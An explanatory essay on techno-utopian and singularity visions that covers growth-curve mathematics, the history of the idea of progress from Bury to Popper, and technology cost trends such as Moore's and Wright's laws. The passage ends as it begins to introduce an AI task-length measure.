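# Techno-Utopian Visions of the Far Future: Exponential Technology, the Singularity and the Idea of Progress

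## What the visions promise and what they assume

A techno-utopian vision describes a future in which advancing technology removes most of the lasting causes of human suffering and limitation. Modern versions make four promises, with varying emphasis: machines will produce so much, so cheaply, that scarcity ends; medicine will cure most diseases and slow or stop ageing; machines will merge with human minds or overtake them; and intelligence, human or artificial, will spread from Earth into space. Scientists, novelists and philosophers have written such visions, and more recently so have the heads of companies that build artificial intelligence (AI).

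### The promised future

Much of this was in print before the electronic computer existed. The crystallographer J. D. Bernal, in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), described people who live in their natural bodies for sixty to a hundred and twenty years and then exchange them for machinery. A surgeon moves the brain into a rigid cylinder, where an artificial heart, lung and digestive system sustain it, and connects its nerves to new organs that can sense radio waves or X-rays. Bernal thought this would postpone death by three hundred or perhaps a thousand years. He also imagined electrical links between brains that would join several people into one compound mind. Younger members would replace those who died, and the shared memories would remain, so the compound mind would be immortal barring accidents. He offered the account "rather as a fable", because surgery and biochemistry were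 too young for him to predict exactly.

Bernal also wanted people to leave the planet. According to the historian Patrick McCray's *Worldly Devils* (2015), Bernal saw Earth's limited resources and unpredictable environment as the first enemy of reason, and proposed settling space in sailing vessels. This complemented his plan to mechanise the body, because he argued that a mechanised body, which needs little oxygen or food, suits space better than an organic one.

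Later writers started from computers instead. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good proposed that machines could design better machines. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined moving a person's mind into a computer. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction author, centred his vision of the future on superhuman intelligence in 1983 and again in 1993.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has done the most to attach dates to these ideas. In books published in 2005 and 2024, he put the decisive transition at around 2045. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) predicts that by then nanotechnology will extend human brains with layers of virtual neurons in the cloud, and people will think with millions of times the computing power that biology gave them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) argued for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of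 this century. Company leaders have since made similar promises. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in October 2024 that powerful AI could compress fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five to ten. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in June 2025 that intelligence and energy would become abundant in the 2030s.

Not all of these authors are optimists. Vinge listed human extinction among the possible results, and Bostrom's best-known book, published in 2014, is largely about how a superintelligent machine could threaten humanity. They belong here because they share the optimists' picture of how technology develops, even where they doubt that people will benefit from the outcome.

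### How things grow

Most of the arguments depend on the shape of a curve, and people often say "exponential" when they mean only "fast". Five shapes matter.

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth adds the same percentage, so the doubling time is constant. In double exponential growth, the percentage rate rises exponentially, but the quantity stays finite at every date. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks as the quantity rises, so the formula reaches infinity at a finite date, called a finite-time singularity. An S-curve, or logistic curve, looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling.

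All five quantities in the table start at 1. At each step, the linear one gains 1 and the exponential one doubles. The double exponential one doubles once in the first step, twice in the second, four times in the third and so on. The hyperbolic one equals 6/(6 − t) after t steps. The S-curve doubles at first, like the exponential, but has a ceiling of 1,000.

| Step | Linear | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic | S-curve |
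|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 128 | 2 | 7.9 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 32,768 | 3 | 15.8 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 2.1 billion | 6 | 31.0 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 9.2 quintillion | infinite | 60.2 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | a number of 308 digits | no value | 506 |

The hyperbolic column is the smallest of the five until step 5, when it equals the linear one, and at step 6 it becomes infinite. Its first doubling takes 3 steps, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the infinitely many doublings take exactly 6 steps in total. The double exponential column passes it early and becomes extremely large, but it is finite at every step.

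If a quantity A grows at a speed proportional to A itself, its growth is exponential. If the speed is proportional to A raised to any power above 1, even 1.001, its growth is hyperbolic. Toby Ord explores the narrow zone between these cases in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). For instance, a speed proportional to A multiplied by its own logarithm gives double exponential growth. A rising percentage growth rate therefore doesn't prove that a quantity will become infinite in finite time. In Ord's example, a quantity grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If this pattern continues, the quantity eventually outgrows every exponential but remains finite at all times.

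Anyone who calls progress in AI "exponential" also has to say in which units. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating, the usual measure of playing strength. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, and Ord points out that the same history is exponential if one plots the odds that a program beats a fixed opponent.

The S-curve causes the most trouble for forecasters because its early part matches an exponential almost perfectly. In a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. At 1% of the ceiling, a rate that would be 40% a year without a ceiling is 39.6%, and few real measurements of technology are precise enough to reveal the difference. In the table, the two columns differ by about 3% at step 5 and 6% at step 6. By step 10 the S-curve has reached only half the exponential's value, and by step 15 it is at 970 while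 the exponential has passed 32,000.

Early data also contain almost no information about where the ceiling is. With a ceiling of one million instead of 1,000, the S-curve would be at 32.0 at step 5 instead of 31.0. A forecaster who has only the first five points, with ordinary measurement error, cannot tell which ceiling is right or whether there is one at all. Better curve-fitting does not help much, so the forecaster needs an independent reason, from physics or economics, to expect a limit at one height rather than another.

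### Three meanings of "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no defined value, often because it has grown to infinity. Futurists borrowed the word, but almost none of them predict that anything will become infinite, so critics who sometimes point out that nothing real can do so are rarely contradicting them. Kurzweil calls the term a metaphor and denies that rates of change will become infinite. Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), found nine meanings in the literature, including infinite progress, and noted that few people, if any, consider infinite progress plausible. If a growth model does reach infinity at some date, it must fail by then, and something the modeller left out must take over first.

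The term "technological singularity" generally refers to a predicted period when technological change becomes so fast, or machines so intelligent, that human affairs change in ways no one can forecast. This definition combines several claims. Sandberg sorted most uses of the term into three groups, and Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI, had earlier grouped them in much the same way.

Accelerating change is the oldest of the three. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated in 1904 from the doubling of coal extraction, and later predicted that the rate of progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The word "singularity" entered the discussion through a conversation with the mathematician John von Neumann, which his friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled in a memorial article, *John von Neumann*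 (1958). Ulam wrote that the ever faster progress of technology seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue as people know them. He was summarizing the conversation rather than quoting it, so it is unclear who chose the word, and his summary does not mention intelligent machines.

Vinge used "singularity" differently, to mean a point beyond which prediction fails. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* traces this use to a short piece he published in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. He wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a turning point that nobody can see past, any more than one can see into the middle of a black hole. This mattered to him as a novelist, because a writer who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead now needed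 a nuclear war in between to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

Ten years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge proposed how the singularity might come about and when. He named four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that become "awake", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He expected the event within thirty years, mainly because three of the four routes depended largely on better hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge read von Neumann as still thinking of normal progress, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Once greater-than-human minds drive events, he wrote, "our models must be discarded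 and a new reality rules".

The third meaning is the intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine intelligence as AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. Good supplied the idea and the name. Yudkowsky compares it to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size. This claim is about a mechanism, whereas accelerating change is about a trend and the horizon is about what people can know.

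Any of the three can hold without the others. If the price of computing kept falling and the economy doubled ever faster, but every machine remained a tool designed by human engineers, change would accelerate without an intelligence explosion. Vinge thought that a world without superhuman minds would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", and he did not count that as the Singularity.

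Sandberg describes a model in which human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence rises in a straight line until it passes the human level. The event would still feel sudden, because people notice differences near the human level far more readily than differences far below it. Vinge's horizon could therefore arrive without acceleration or an intelligence explosion. An explosion doesn't require earlier acceleration either, since it could follow a long period of slow progress if one laboratory found the right design.

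An intelligence explosion would not necessarily make the future unpredictable. The argument that it would, which Yudkowsky illustrates with the chess computer Deep Blue, is that predicting its moves requires playing at its level. But a spectator who cannot guess a single move can still predict with some confidence who will win. Similarly, people who knew what a superhuman machine was trying to achieve might foresee the general result without foreseeing the steps. It is far from certain that they would know this, and even the possibility only reduces the limit on prediction rather than removing it.

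In their strong forms, accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion conflict. Yudkowsky's example is a forecaster who extends today's trend in computer hardware to 2099, past the arrival of machines more intelligent than people. The forecast contradicts the event horizon, which holds that people cannot predict what happens after such machines arrive. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion, because these machines should make progress much faster than the old trend. Kurzweil's date of 2045 avoids the worst of these conflicts because it marks the transition itself. He also expects people to enhance their own minds quickly enough to adapt. Still, falling computing prices are evidence for accelerating change, and the other two ideas need further argument.

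### Seven assumptions

The visions differ in how much they take for granted. Bernal's mechanised bodies require no particular growth curve, only enough time and a belief that the change is worth having. Vinge needs machines that surpass people and a reason why nobody will stop them, but he does not need the result to be good. Kurzweil comes closest to relying on everything at once. Taken together, the visions rest on seven assumptions:

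1. Direction: human history as a whole moves upward, despite setbacks.
2. Exponential improvement: important technologies get better by a roughly constant percentage each year, for decades at a time.
3. Acceleration: the percentage rate of growth, in technology or in the whole economy, itself rises over time.
4. Self-improving machines: AI systems will take over the work of building better AI systems, and each generation will speed up the next.
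5. Distant limits: the ceilings that physics and resources set lie so far above present levels that growth can transform human life before reaching them.
6. Betterment: more powerful technology makes people's lives better.
7. Inevitability: no government, company or public can stop the outcome, whatever they decide.

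## Progress as a law of history

The belief that history as a whole moves upward is much older than any chart of computing prices. In *The Idea of Progress* (1920), the Cambridge historian J. B. Bury defined the idea as the belief that "civilisation has moved, is moving, and will move in a desirable direction". For Bury, a writer who notices past improvement or expects a few more discoveries does not yet hold the idea. The movement has to continue indefinitely, and it has to follow from human nature and society, because progress that depends on a god's will is only Providence. Bury also thought that nobody could prove the idea, because we would have to know the destination to know that the direction is desirable.

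### What the idea combines

The definition combines the claims that knowledge accumulates, that it must keep accumulating whatever particular people do, that the result improves human life, and that it improves human character. People have accepted some of these claims while rejecting others.

The Roman philosopher Seneca expected later generations to explain comets and much else, but he saw no benefit to mankind in the new knowledge and remarked that human wickedness had not fully developed yet. Bernard de Fontenelle, whom Bury credits with the first complete theory of progress in knowledge (1688), argued that such progress was inevitable. He reasoned that if Descartes had never been born, someone else would have done his work, because each science can develop only after certain others have. But he thought that human passions never change and would keep causing wars. The English historian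 Henry Thomas Buckle argued in 1857 that knowledge had raised Europe from barbarism while human morals had not improved, so he thought life could get better without any improvement in character.

Other writers accepted that knowledge accumulates but did not think progress was inevitable. William Wotton, an English scholar of the 1690s, showed that modern science had surpassed ancient science, but he feared that the next age might fall back because people were neglecting mathematics and physics. The French philosopher Charles Renouvier held that societies are equally capable of progress and regress.

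Evidence that knowledge accumulates therefore doesn't establish the other claims, and Bury thought even this evidence was thin. Science had advanced without interruption for three or four hundred years, but he thought this gave little basis for predicting the next four hundred centuries. Scientific instruments, for instance, might reach a point where nobody can improve them further.

### Cycles and Providence

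According to Bury, most ancient thinkers regarded time as an enemy. In Plato's myth, a god guides the world for 36,000 years, then lets go, and it decays for another 36,000 until he takes control again. Some Pythagoreans believed that each cycle repeats the one before in every detail, with endless Trojan Wars. No invention can make a lasting difference in such a world. The emperor Marcus Aurelius wrote that a man of forty with moderate intelligence has seen everything past and everything to come.

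Christian writers replaced the cyclical view of history with a linear one. For Augustine, history happens once and leads to a goal, but the goal is the happiness of a minority in another world, and God brings it about. He would have considered history complete if the world had ended in his own lifetime. Roger Bacon, the thirteenth-century friar who championed experiment, expected the Antichrist soon and recommended inventions partly as weapons against him. Bury thought that the Christian view accustomed Europeans to seeing meaning in history, so that they could not return to a cyclical view once they stopped believing in Providence. Other writers have gone further and called progress a secularised Christianity.

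Bury's conclusion that the ancients lacked the idea of progress depends a good deal on his definition. The Epicureans taught that people had risen from a beastlike condition by their own intelligence, without divine help. Bury excludes them because they took no interest in further improvement and expected the universe to eventually fall into ruin.

### Condorcet's argument

The Marquis de Condorcet, a mathematician and a supporter of the French Revolution, wrote his *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind* in 1793, while hiding from Robespierre. It appeared in 1795, after his death. He divided history into ten epochs and marked the divisions mainly by steps in knowledge, such as alphabetic writing, printing and the philosophy of Descartes. The tenth epoch lies in the future. His case for it runs roughly as follows:

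1. History shows knowledge growing, despite interruptions.
2. Printing, sound scientific methods, better communications and the large number of people who now study science rule out another dark age.
3. Errors in politics and morals come from false ideas about nature, so people who understand nature better will also govern and behave better.
4. Improvement will therefore continue for as long as the Earth keeps its place in the cosmos and people keep their faculties.

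Condorcet used the second step to try to answer the obvious objection, the fall of Rome, and his answer is reasonable as far as knowledge is concerned. His argument depends most on the third step, which has the least support. Bury objected that Condorcet pictured people reasoning outside any society and treated institutions as tools of oppression, although lasting progress depends on stable institutions. The Terror was also awkward evidence for Condorcet, since many of its leaders shared the philosophers' optimism.

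Condorcet expected that in the tenth epoch war would cease, women would gain equality with men, and poorer nations would catch up with France and the United States. He expected insurance and education to reduce inequality within each country, without abolishing private property. Even if the brain's capacity stayed fixed, he thought, new instruments and methods would extend the range and speed of thought.

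Condorcet also expected lives to lengthen indefinitely as medicine, food and working conditions improved. People would still die, but eventually only from unusual accidents or from a slow decay of the vital forces, and nobody could set a limit on how long they would live before that decay. He saw that "indefinitely" could mean two things. The average lifespan might keep approaching a ceiling without passing it, or it might in time exceed any given number of years. He admitted he did not know which was true. A forecaster who has data from only the early part of an S-curve likewise cannot tell whether growth will level off.

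### Laws of stages and of evolution

Condorcet wanted to forecast from general laws of society but, as Bury points out, never found one. Auguste Comte thought he had found such a law. His *Course of Positive Philosophy* (1830–1842) argued that every branch of knowledge passes through three stages, in which people explain events first by gods, then by abstractions, and finally by observed regularities. He reasoned that the history of society follows the same order because opinions ultimately govern society. In his view, individuals and governments could speed up or slow down the sequence but not reverse it.

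Comte tested his law of three stages only on Europe, leaving out India and China as a confusing complication. In the third and final stage, scientists would direct society, and its main features would no longer change. He predicted that serious wars among the leading nations would cease, but the Crimean War broke out during his lifetime.

Herbert Spencer relied on biology instead. In *Social Statics* (1851) he argued that everything changes, including human nature, and that all evil comes from a poor fit between a living thing and its conditions. Since living things constantly adapt, he reasoned, both the misfit and the evil must shrink. He called the eventual perfection of humanity "logically certain", just as it is certain that all men will die. In his account, progress comes more from people adapting to social life and passing the change on to their children than from growing knowledge.

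Spencer's argument depends on parents passing acquired habits and aptitudes to their children by biological inheritance. In 1920 Bury reported that experts still disagreed about this, but genetics has since ruled out this kind of inheritance. Another objection, which doesn't depend on genetics, is that people alter their surroundings as they adapt to them, so every adjustment may create a new misfit, and nothing guarantees that the misfits get smaller. The biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, concluded that social progress means resisting the natural process at every step.

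### Henry Adams puts dates on the law

None of these laws specified a timescale. The American historian Henry Adams, whom Fisher and Severini count as an overlooked forerunner of the singularity idea, tried to supply one. In his 1904 law of acceleration, he measured progress by coal output, which he estimated had doubled worldwide about every ten years between 1840 and 1900.

He meant output as useful power. He said engines in 1900 got three or four times more power from each ton of coal than engines in 1840. Doubling every ten years would have increased power 64-fold over those sixty years, so coal tonnage must have risen only about 16 to 21 times, doubling every fourteen or fifteen years. He checked the ten-year rate against ocean steamers. A ship of 1905 had 30,000 horsepower, and halving that every ten years gives 234 for 1835, which he considered accurate enough.

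A constant doubling time, however, means that the growth rate is not increasing. Adams derived the increase from the centuries before 1800, for which he assumed a doubling time of twenty-five or fifty years without comparable measurements. The ten-year doubling time also did not last. If it had continued from 1900 to 2025, the power in use would have grown by a factor of almost 6,000, whereas world energy use has grown by a factor in the tens.

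In January 1909 Adams finished a more ambitious essay, "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", which appeared after his death in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (1919). He borrowed the idea of phases from the physical chemist Willard Gibbs. He supposed that human thought passes through phases, as ice turns to water and water to steam. A Religious Phase lasted until about 1600, followed by a Mechanical Phase, an Electric Phase and then an Ethereal Phase, named after the ether that physicists of the time believed to fill space.

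Henry Adams assumed that the average speed of each phase is the square of the previous phase's speed, as in the series 6, 36, 1,296. Each phase therefore lasts the square root of the previous phase's length in years. If the Mechanical Phase ran for 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, the Electric Phase should last about seventeen and a half years, until 1917. The Ethereal Phase should then last about four years, and thought would reach "the limit of its possibilities" in 1921. If the Mechanical Phase lasted another hundred years, thought would reach that limit in about 2025.

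The arithmetic is correct apart from small rounding differences. However, Fisher and Severini conflate two statements when they report that Adams expected "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Adams used that phrase for the twentieth century as a whole, whose speed would be 1,296 squared, or about 1.7 million.

The table applies his rule to several sets of dates. He worked out results for the first two. The others use limits he mentioned as possible.

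| Mechanical Phase | Length in years | Electric Phase | Ethereal Phase | Thought reaches its limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1600–1900 | 300 | 17.3 years | 4.2 years | 1921 |
| 1600–2000 | 400 | 20.0 years | 4.5 years | 2024 |
| 1500–1900 | 400 | 20.0 years | 4.5 years | 1924 |
| 1700–1900 | 200 | 14.1 years | 3.8 years | 1917 |
| 1600–1870 | 270 | 16.4 years | 4.1 years | 1890 |

The result depends almost entirely on the date chosen for the end of the Mechanical Phase and the start of the Electric Phase. Moving that date changes the result almost year for year, while moving the beginning of the Mechanical Phase by two centuries changes it by only seven years. Adams thought that a physicist might well choose 1870, about when the dynamo came into use. That date would mean that thought had reached its limit nineteen years before he finished the essay.

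The choice of unit matters even more. The square root of 300 is about 17, so the rule gives 17 years only if one counts in years. Counted in months, the same period is 3,600, whose square root is 60 months, and the rule then puts the end in 1905. Counting in decades gives 1978, and counting in centuries gives 2204. A defender could treat the year as a constant fitted to the past, since squaring 300 gives 90,000 years for the Religious Phase, not far from the hundred thousand that Adams thought most anthropologists would require for the origin of human thought. But the rule would then have one adjustable constant and only one past ratio to fit it to, which leaves no data for testing it.

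The rule doesn't lead to a finite-time singularity. Repeated square roots of a number above 1 approach 1, so later phases would last 2.0, 1.4 and 1.2 years, and they could continue forever without any being shorter than a year. Adams has thought stop in 1921 or 2025 because the Ethereal Phase was the last on his list, and physicists soon abandoned the ether.

Adams might have accepted much of this. He said he was guessing "merely for the amusement of guessing", and he left the real values to physicists. He was also unsure what would follow the last phase. Thought might settle into a long stationary period, or people might gain control of "cosmic forces on a cosmic scale".

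### Popper's objections

Better data would not have rescued Adams if the philosopher Karl Popper was right. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper attacked the whole project of finding laws of historical development and predicting the future from them. Two of his arguments bear on progress. One is about laws:

1. A scientific law covers every case of a certain kind, and scientists test it on new cases.
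2. The development of humanity is a single process, with no second case to test.
3. A statement that this process has moved in some direction therefore describes a trend, however accurate it is.
4. A trend lasts only as long as the conditions that sustain it, and one that has lasted for centuries can end within a decade.
5. Nobody can therefore predict the future from the trend alone, without knowing the conditions and whether they will last.

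John Stuart Mill had anticipated part of this in 1843. According to Bury, Mill warned that a regular sequence in history is only an "empirical law", which may not hold beyond the period it was derived from. Mill hoped to turn such sequences into genuine laws by deducing them from psychology. Popper answered that even a fully explained trend depends on its starting conditions.

One can challenge the second premise by comparing many societies instead of treating humanity as one case. But this gives little support to belief in progress, because, as Spencer's critics had already pointed out, the great civilisations of the past typically advanced to a certain point and then stagnated or declined.

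Popper's other argument is about knowledge:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will discover later, because a prediction that contained the discovery would already be the discovery.
3. Nobody can therefore predict the future course of history, so far as it depends on new knowledge.

Popper thought the second premise was a matter of logic, so it held for a calculating machine or a whole society of scientists as much as for one person. If he was right, Vinge's horizon is less new than it seems, because people have never been able to predict what comes after their own next discoveries.

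The usual reply is that a forecaster can predict a total without predicting its parts. Buckle had reasoned similarly from the Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet's finding that the same crimes recur at nearly the same rate each year, although nobody can tell who will commit them. Buckle inferred too quickly that general laws govern history, since a steady average is not evidence of a direction. But the point about totals is sound. An engineer in 1870 could have predicted that ships would have far more powerful engines by 1900 without being able to design one. Popper's second premise rules out knowing the content of a discovery in advance, but not predicting how many discoveries people will make or how much those discoveries will improve some measured quantity. Popper himself accepted that many social predictions remain possible.

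The reply therefore succeeds against a blanket ban on forecasting technology. It doesn't answer the argument about laws, because a curve of total horsepower or computing power is a trend like any other. Anyone who extends the curve has to say which conditions sustain it, such as continued investment or physical room for improvement, and why those conditions should last. Statistics can be used to test how well such forecasts have done for particular technologies.

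The reply is also much weaker for the consequences of technology, which often depend on the particular discovery. Adams remarked in 1904 that, at the current rate of progress, bombs would double in force every ten years, which would be a sixteenfold increase over the next forty years. The Hiroshima bomb of 1945 had the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT, over a thousand times that of the largest conventional bombs of the same war. Even a forecaster who had predicted that force correctly could not have inferred from it how governments would behave once several of them had such weapons.

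## Exponential improvement in particular technologies

Gordon Moore identified the best-known trend in technology from a handful of data points. In April 1965 Moore, who directed research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, published a short article in the magazine *Electronics* called *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*. An integrated circuit, or chip, holds many transistors and other components on one piece of silicon. Moore asked how many components a chip should hold to minimize the cost of each one. Adding components spreads the cost of packaging the chip over more of them, but beyond some number defects ruin too many chips. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. That number had roughly doubled every year, and Moore expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975.

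In 1975 Moore lowered his predicted rate. Progress had come from larger chips, finer components and layouts that wasted less space. He thought designers had almost exhausted the gains from layout, so he expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by 1980. Doubling every two years produces a 32-fold increase over a decade, compared with a 1,024-fold increase from doubling every year.

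The slower rate held for decades, partly because chip firms treated it as a target. Intel's 4004 processor of 1971 had 2,300 transistors and Apple's M1 Max of 2021 had 57 billion, a doubling every two years. But the newer chip also has about 36 times the area, so the number of transistors per square millimetre doubled only about every two and a half years.

### Cost against time and cost against production

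In 1936, the American aircraft engineer Theodore Paul Wright reported in *Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes* that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) notes that Wright considered only improvements in manufacturing a fixed design.

Later writers turned both findings into general statements about cost, which *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) sets side by side. In Moore's law, cost falls exponentially with time. In Wright's law, it falls as a power of cumulative production, the total number of units ever made:

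- Moore: C = C₀ · e^(−at), where t is time and a is the rate of decline.
- Wright: C = C₁ · x^(−w), where x is cumulative production and w measures how much producers learn from it. Wright's 20% corresponds to w = 0.32.

Moore's law relates cost to time and Wright's law relates it to cumulative production, but both fit the same data perfectly if cumulative production grows exponentially. Substituting x = x₀ · e^(gt) into Wright's formula gives a cost proportional to e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law with a = wg. For example, if cumulative production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts cost by 20%, then cost falls by 20% every three years, or about 7% a year.

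Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues tested Moore's law, Wright's law and four other formulas on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data, in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). For each past year, they fitted the formulas only to the data available by then and compared the resulting forecasts with what happened, a method called hindcasting. According to the summary quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), Wright's law forecast best, "but Moore's law is not far behind". Moore's law did nearly as well because production had grown roughly exponentially for most of the technologies. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that when one law forecast too low a cost, the other usually did too, by a similar amount, and that Wright's law was only slightly more accurate.

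If Wright's law describes a cause, a government can make solar panels cheaper by ordering more of them, but if costs fall only with time, ordering more would lower the cost no faster than waiting. Falling costs may also cause production to rise, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Data in which cost and production both change smoothly cannot distinguish these explanations.

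### Forecasts with error bars

Popper objected to extending trends because they last only as long as the conditions behind them. Hindcasting can measure how inaccurate such extensions have been in the past, though it cannot identify those conditions. Farmer and Lafond measured this inaccuracy for 53 technologies in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015). They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, in which it falls each year by an average amount, the drift, plus or minus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so after an unusually bad year the forecaster extends the trend from the higher cost and doesn't expect cost to return to the old line.

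In the simplest version, the squared error that a forecaster should expect, in logarithms, is

s² × (T + T²/n),

where s is the typical size of the yearly shock, T is the number of years ahead and n is the number of years of past data. The first term covers the shocks still to come. The second arises because n years of data give only a rough estimate of the drift, and a small mistake in the drift grows with every year of the forecast. For horizons longer than the record, the second term is the larger.

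Suppose a device costs $100 today, and its cost has fallen by about 9.5% a year for 20 years (0.10 in logarithms), with yearly shocks of about 10%. The central forecast for ten years ahead is 100 × e^(−1), or $37. The expected squared error in logarithms is 0.01 × (10 + 100/20) = 0.15, so the typical error is 0.39. The 95% range extends 1.96 times that far on either side. In dollars, it runs from $37 divided by 2.14 to $37 multiplied by 2.14, or about $17 to $79.

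Real shocks tend to persist, so Farmer and Lafond let part of each year's shock carry over into the next. The last column of the table uses a carry-over of 63%, the value that best matched the forecast errors in their data.

| Years ahead | Central forecast | 95% range, independent shocks | 95% range, persistent shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $37 | $17 to $79 | $13 to $102 |
| 20 | $13.50 | $3.90 to $47 | $2.50 to $73 |
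| 40 | $1.80 | $0.21 to $16 | $0.10 to $34 |

When shocks to a device's cost persist, even twenty years of steady decline do not quite rule out the cost being the same in ten years as it is today. The forecast is still informative, since a large fall is much more likely than none. When Farmer and Lafond rescaled forecast errors for the length of the forecast and the volatility of each technology, the errors from very different technologies followed nearly the same distribution. Forecasters can therefore use data from other technologies to put realistic error bars on forecasts for a technology with a short record. These error bars still assume that the underlying drift never changes.

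### Curves that stopped

A technology's rate of improvement sometimes changes. The Douglas DC-3, which entered airline service in 1936, cruised at about 330 kilometres per hour, and the Boeing 707 of 1958 at about 900. A forecaster who extended that rate of growth would have expected airliners to fly at more than 19,000 kilometres per hour by 2026. They still fly at about 900, because drag and fuel costs rise steeply near the speed of sound. Faster airliners were technically possible, and Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but few travellers would pay to fly on it.

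Progress in coal-fired electricity stalled for another reason, the price of its fuel. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity* separates the cost of American coal power into its parts. The cost of building a plant fell from 1902 to 1970, rose until about 1990 and then levelled off. The price of coal fluctuated without any long-run trend, so it would eventually have set a floor under the cost of electricity even if plants had kept getting cheaper. The same can happen to any product in which only some components improve.

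Clock speed, the number of basic steps a processor takes per second, rose rapidly until about 2004 but has increased little since, because faster chips became too hot. Transistor counts kept rising, and designers used the extra transistors to do more work in parallel. Likewise, airliners became safer and burned less fuel per passenger while their speed stayed the same. Defenders of exponential progress can fairly reply that engineers move their effort to whichever measure still has room to improve, but an analyst who can switch measures after the fact will nearly always find one that is rising.

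The choice of technologies raises the same problem. Suppose that 100 technologies are improving exponentially, and that each has an even chance of stalling in any decade. After thirty years, about 12 are still improving. A chart of those 12 shows three decades of exponential growth, but each has only an even chance of continuing for a fourth.

Hindcasting counts the failed forecasts within each record, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Cost databases contain the technologies that someone thought worth recording, which are rarely the failures. Farmer and Lafond also kept only technologies whose past improvement was statistically significant, which is reasonable for a study of how improvement continues. Their results therefore apply to technologies with an established record of falling cost, and show little about how many technologies ever acquire one. A fairer test of the general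 claim would be to select technologies as of some past date, without regard to how they later turned out, and follow all of them.

### The rising cost of steady progress

Sustaining a technology's improvement may take more and more research. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020) measured research productivity, the rate of improvement in a technology divided by the research effort spent on it. They calculated effort by dividing spending on research and development by the wages of highly educated workers, which gives roughly the number of researchers the money could employ.

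The density of transistors on chips grew steadily by about 35% a year from the early 1970s. But by 2014 the industry needed more than 18 times as many researchers to sustain that growth as it had in 1971. Research productivity in chips therefore fell by a factor of 18, or about 7% a year. For the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed somewhat, so research productivity fell by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years. Bloom and colleagues also found declines in the productivity of medical research and research to improve crop yields.

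Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole. They studied single technologies partly to test whether the economy-wide decline arose because researchers now work on more kinds of product. In that case, each product line would get a smaller share of the total effort, and research in each could be as productive as ever. A better objection to their finding is that chip firms also spent research money on saving power and on new kinds of processor. If so, counting all of that money as research on density exaggerates the decline, but the other work would have to account for most of the 18-fold increase in research effort to eliminate it.

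The simplest version of their model shows what the curve depends on. Let A be the level of the technology and S the research effort, and suppose that

growth rate of A = k × S × A^(−β),

where k is a constant and β measures how quickly further progress gets harder. If S grows exponentially, A settles into exponential growth too, at the growth rate of S divided by β. If S stays constant, A keeps rising, but its percentage growth rate falls. With the figures for chips, β is about 0.2. Had the industry frozen its research effort at some point, density growth would have fallen from 35% a year to half that after about 15 years, and to a quarter after about 44.

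A long exponential record is evidence about research budgets as well as technology. Firms expanded their research because each new generation of chips sold well enough to fund the next. This expansion cannot continue indefinitely with human researchers. If 1% of a fixed workforce does research and the number of researchers doubles every 13 years, everyone is a researcher after 86 years. The techno-utopian reading of Moore's law, in which progress sustains itself without outside help, requires research productivity to stay roughly constant or rise. Bloom and colleagues found that it fell, at least while people did the research. Kurzweil argues that new technologies take over when old ones reach their limits, forming a chain of S-curves, but someone still has to fund each new technology.

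### The length of tasks that AI can finish

The exponential that people now cite most often for AI comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure. It expresses the difficulty of a task as the time a skilled person needs for it, and then finds how difficult a task each AI model can manage:

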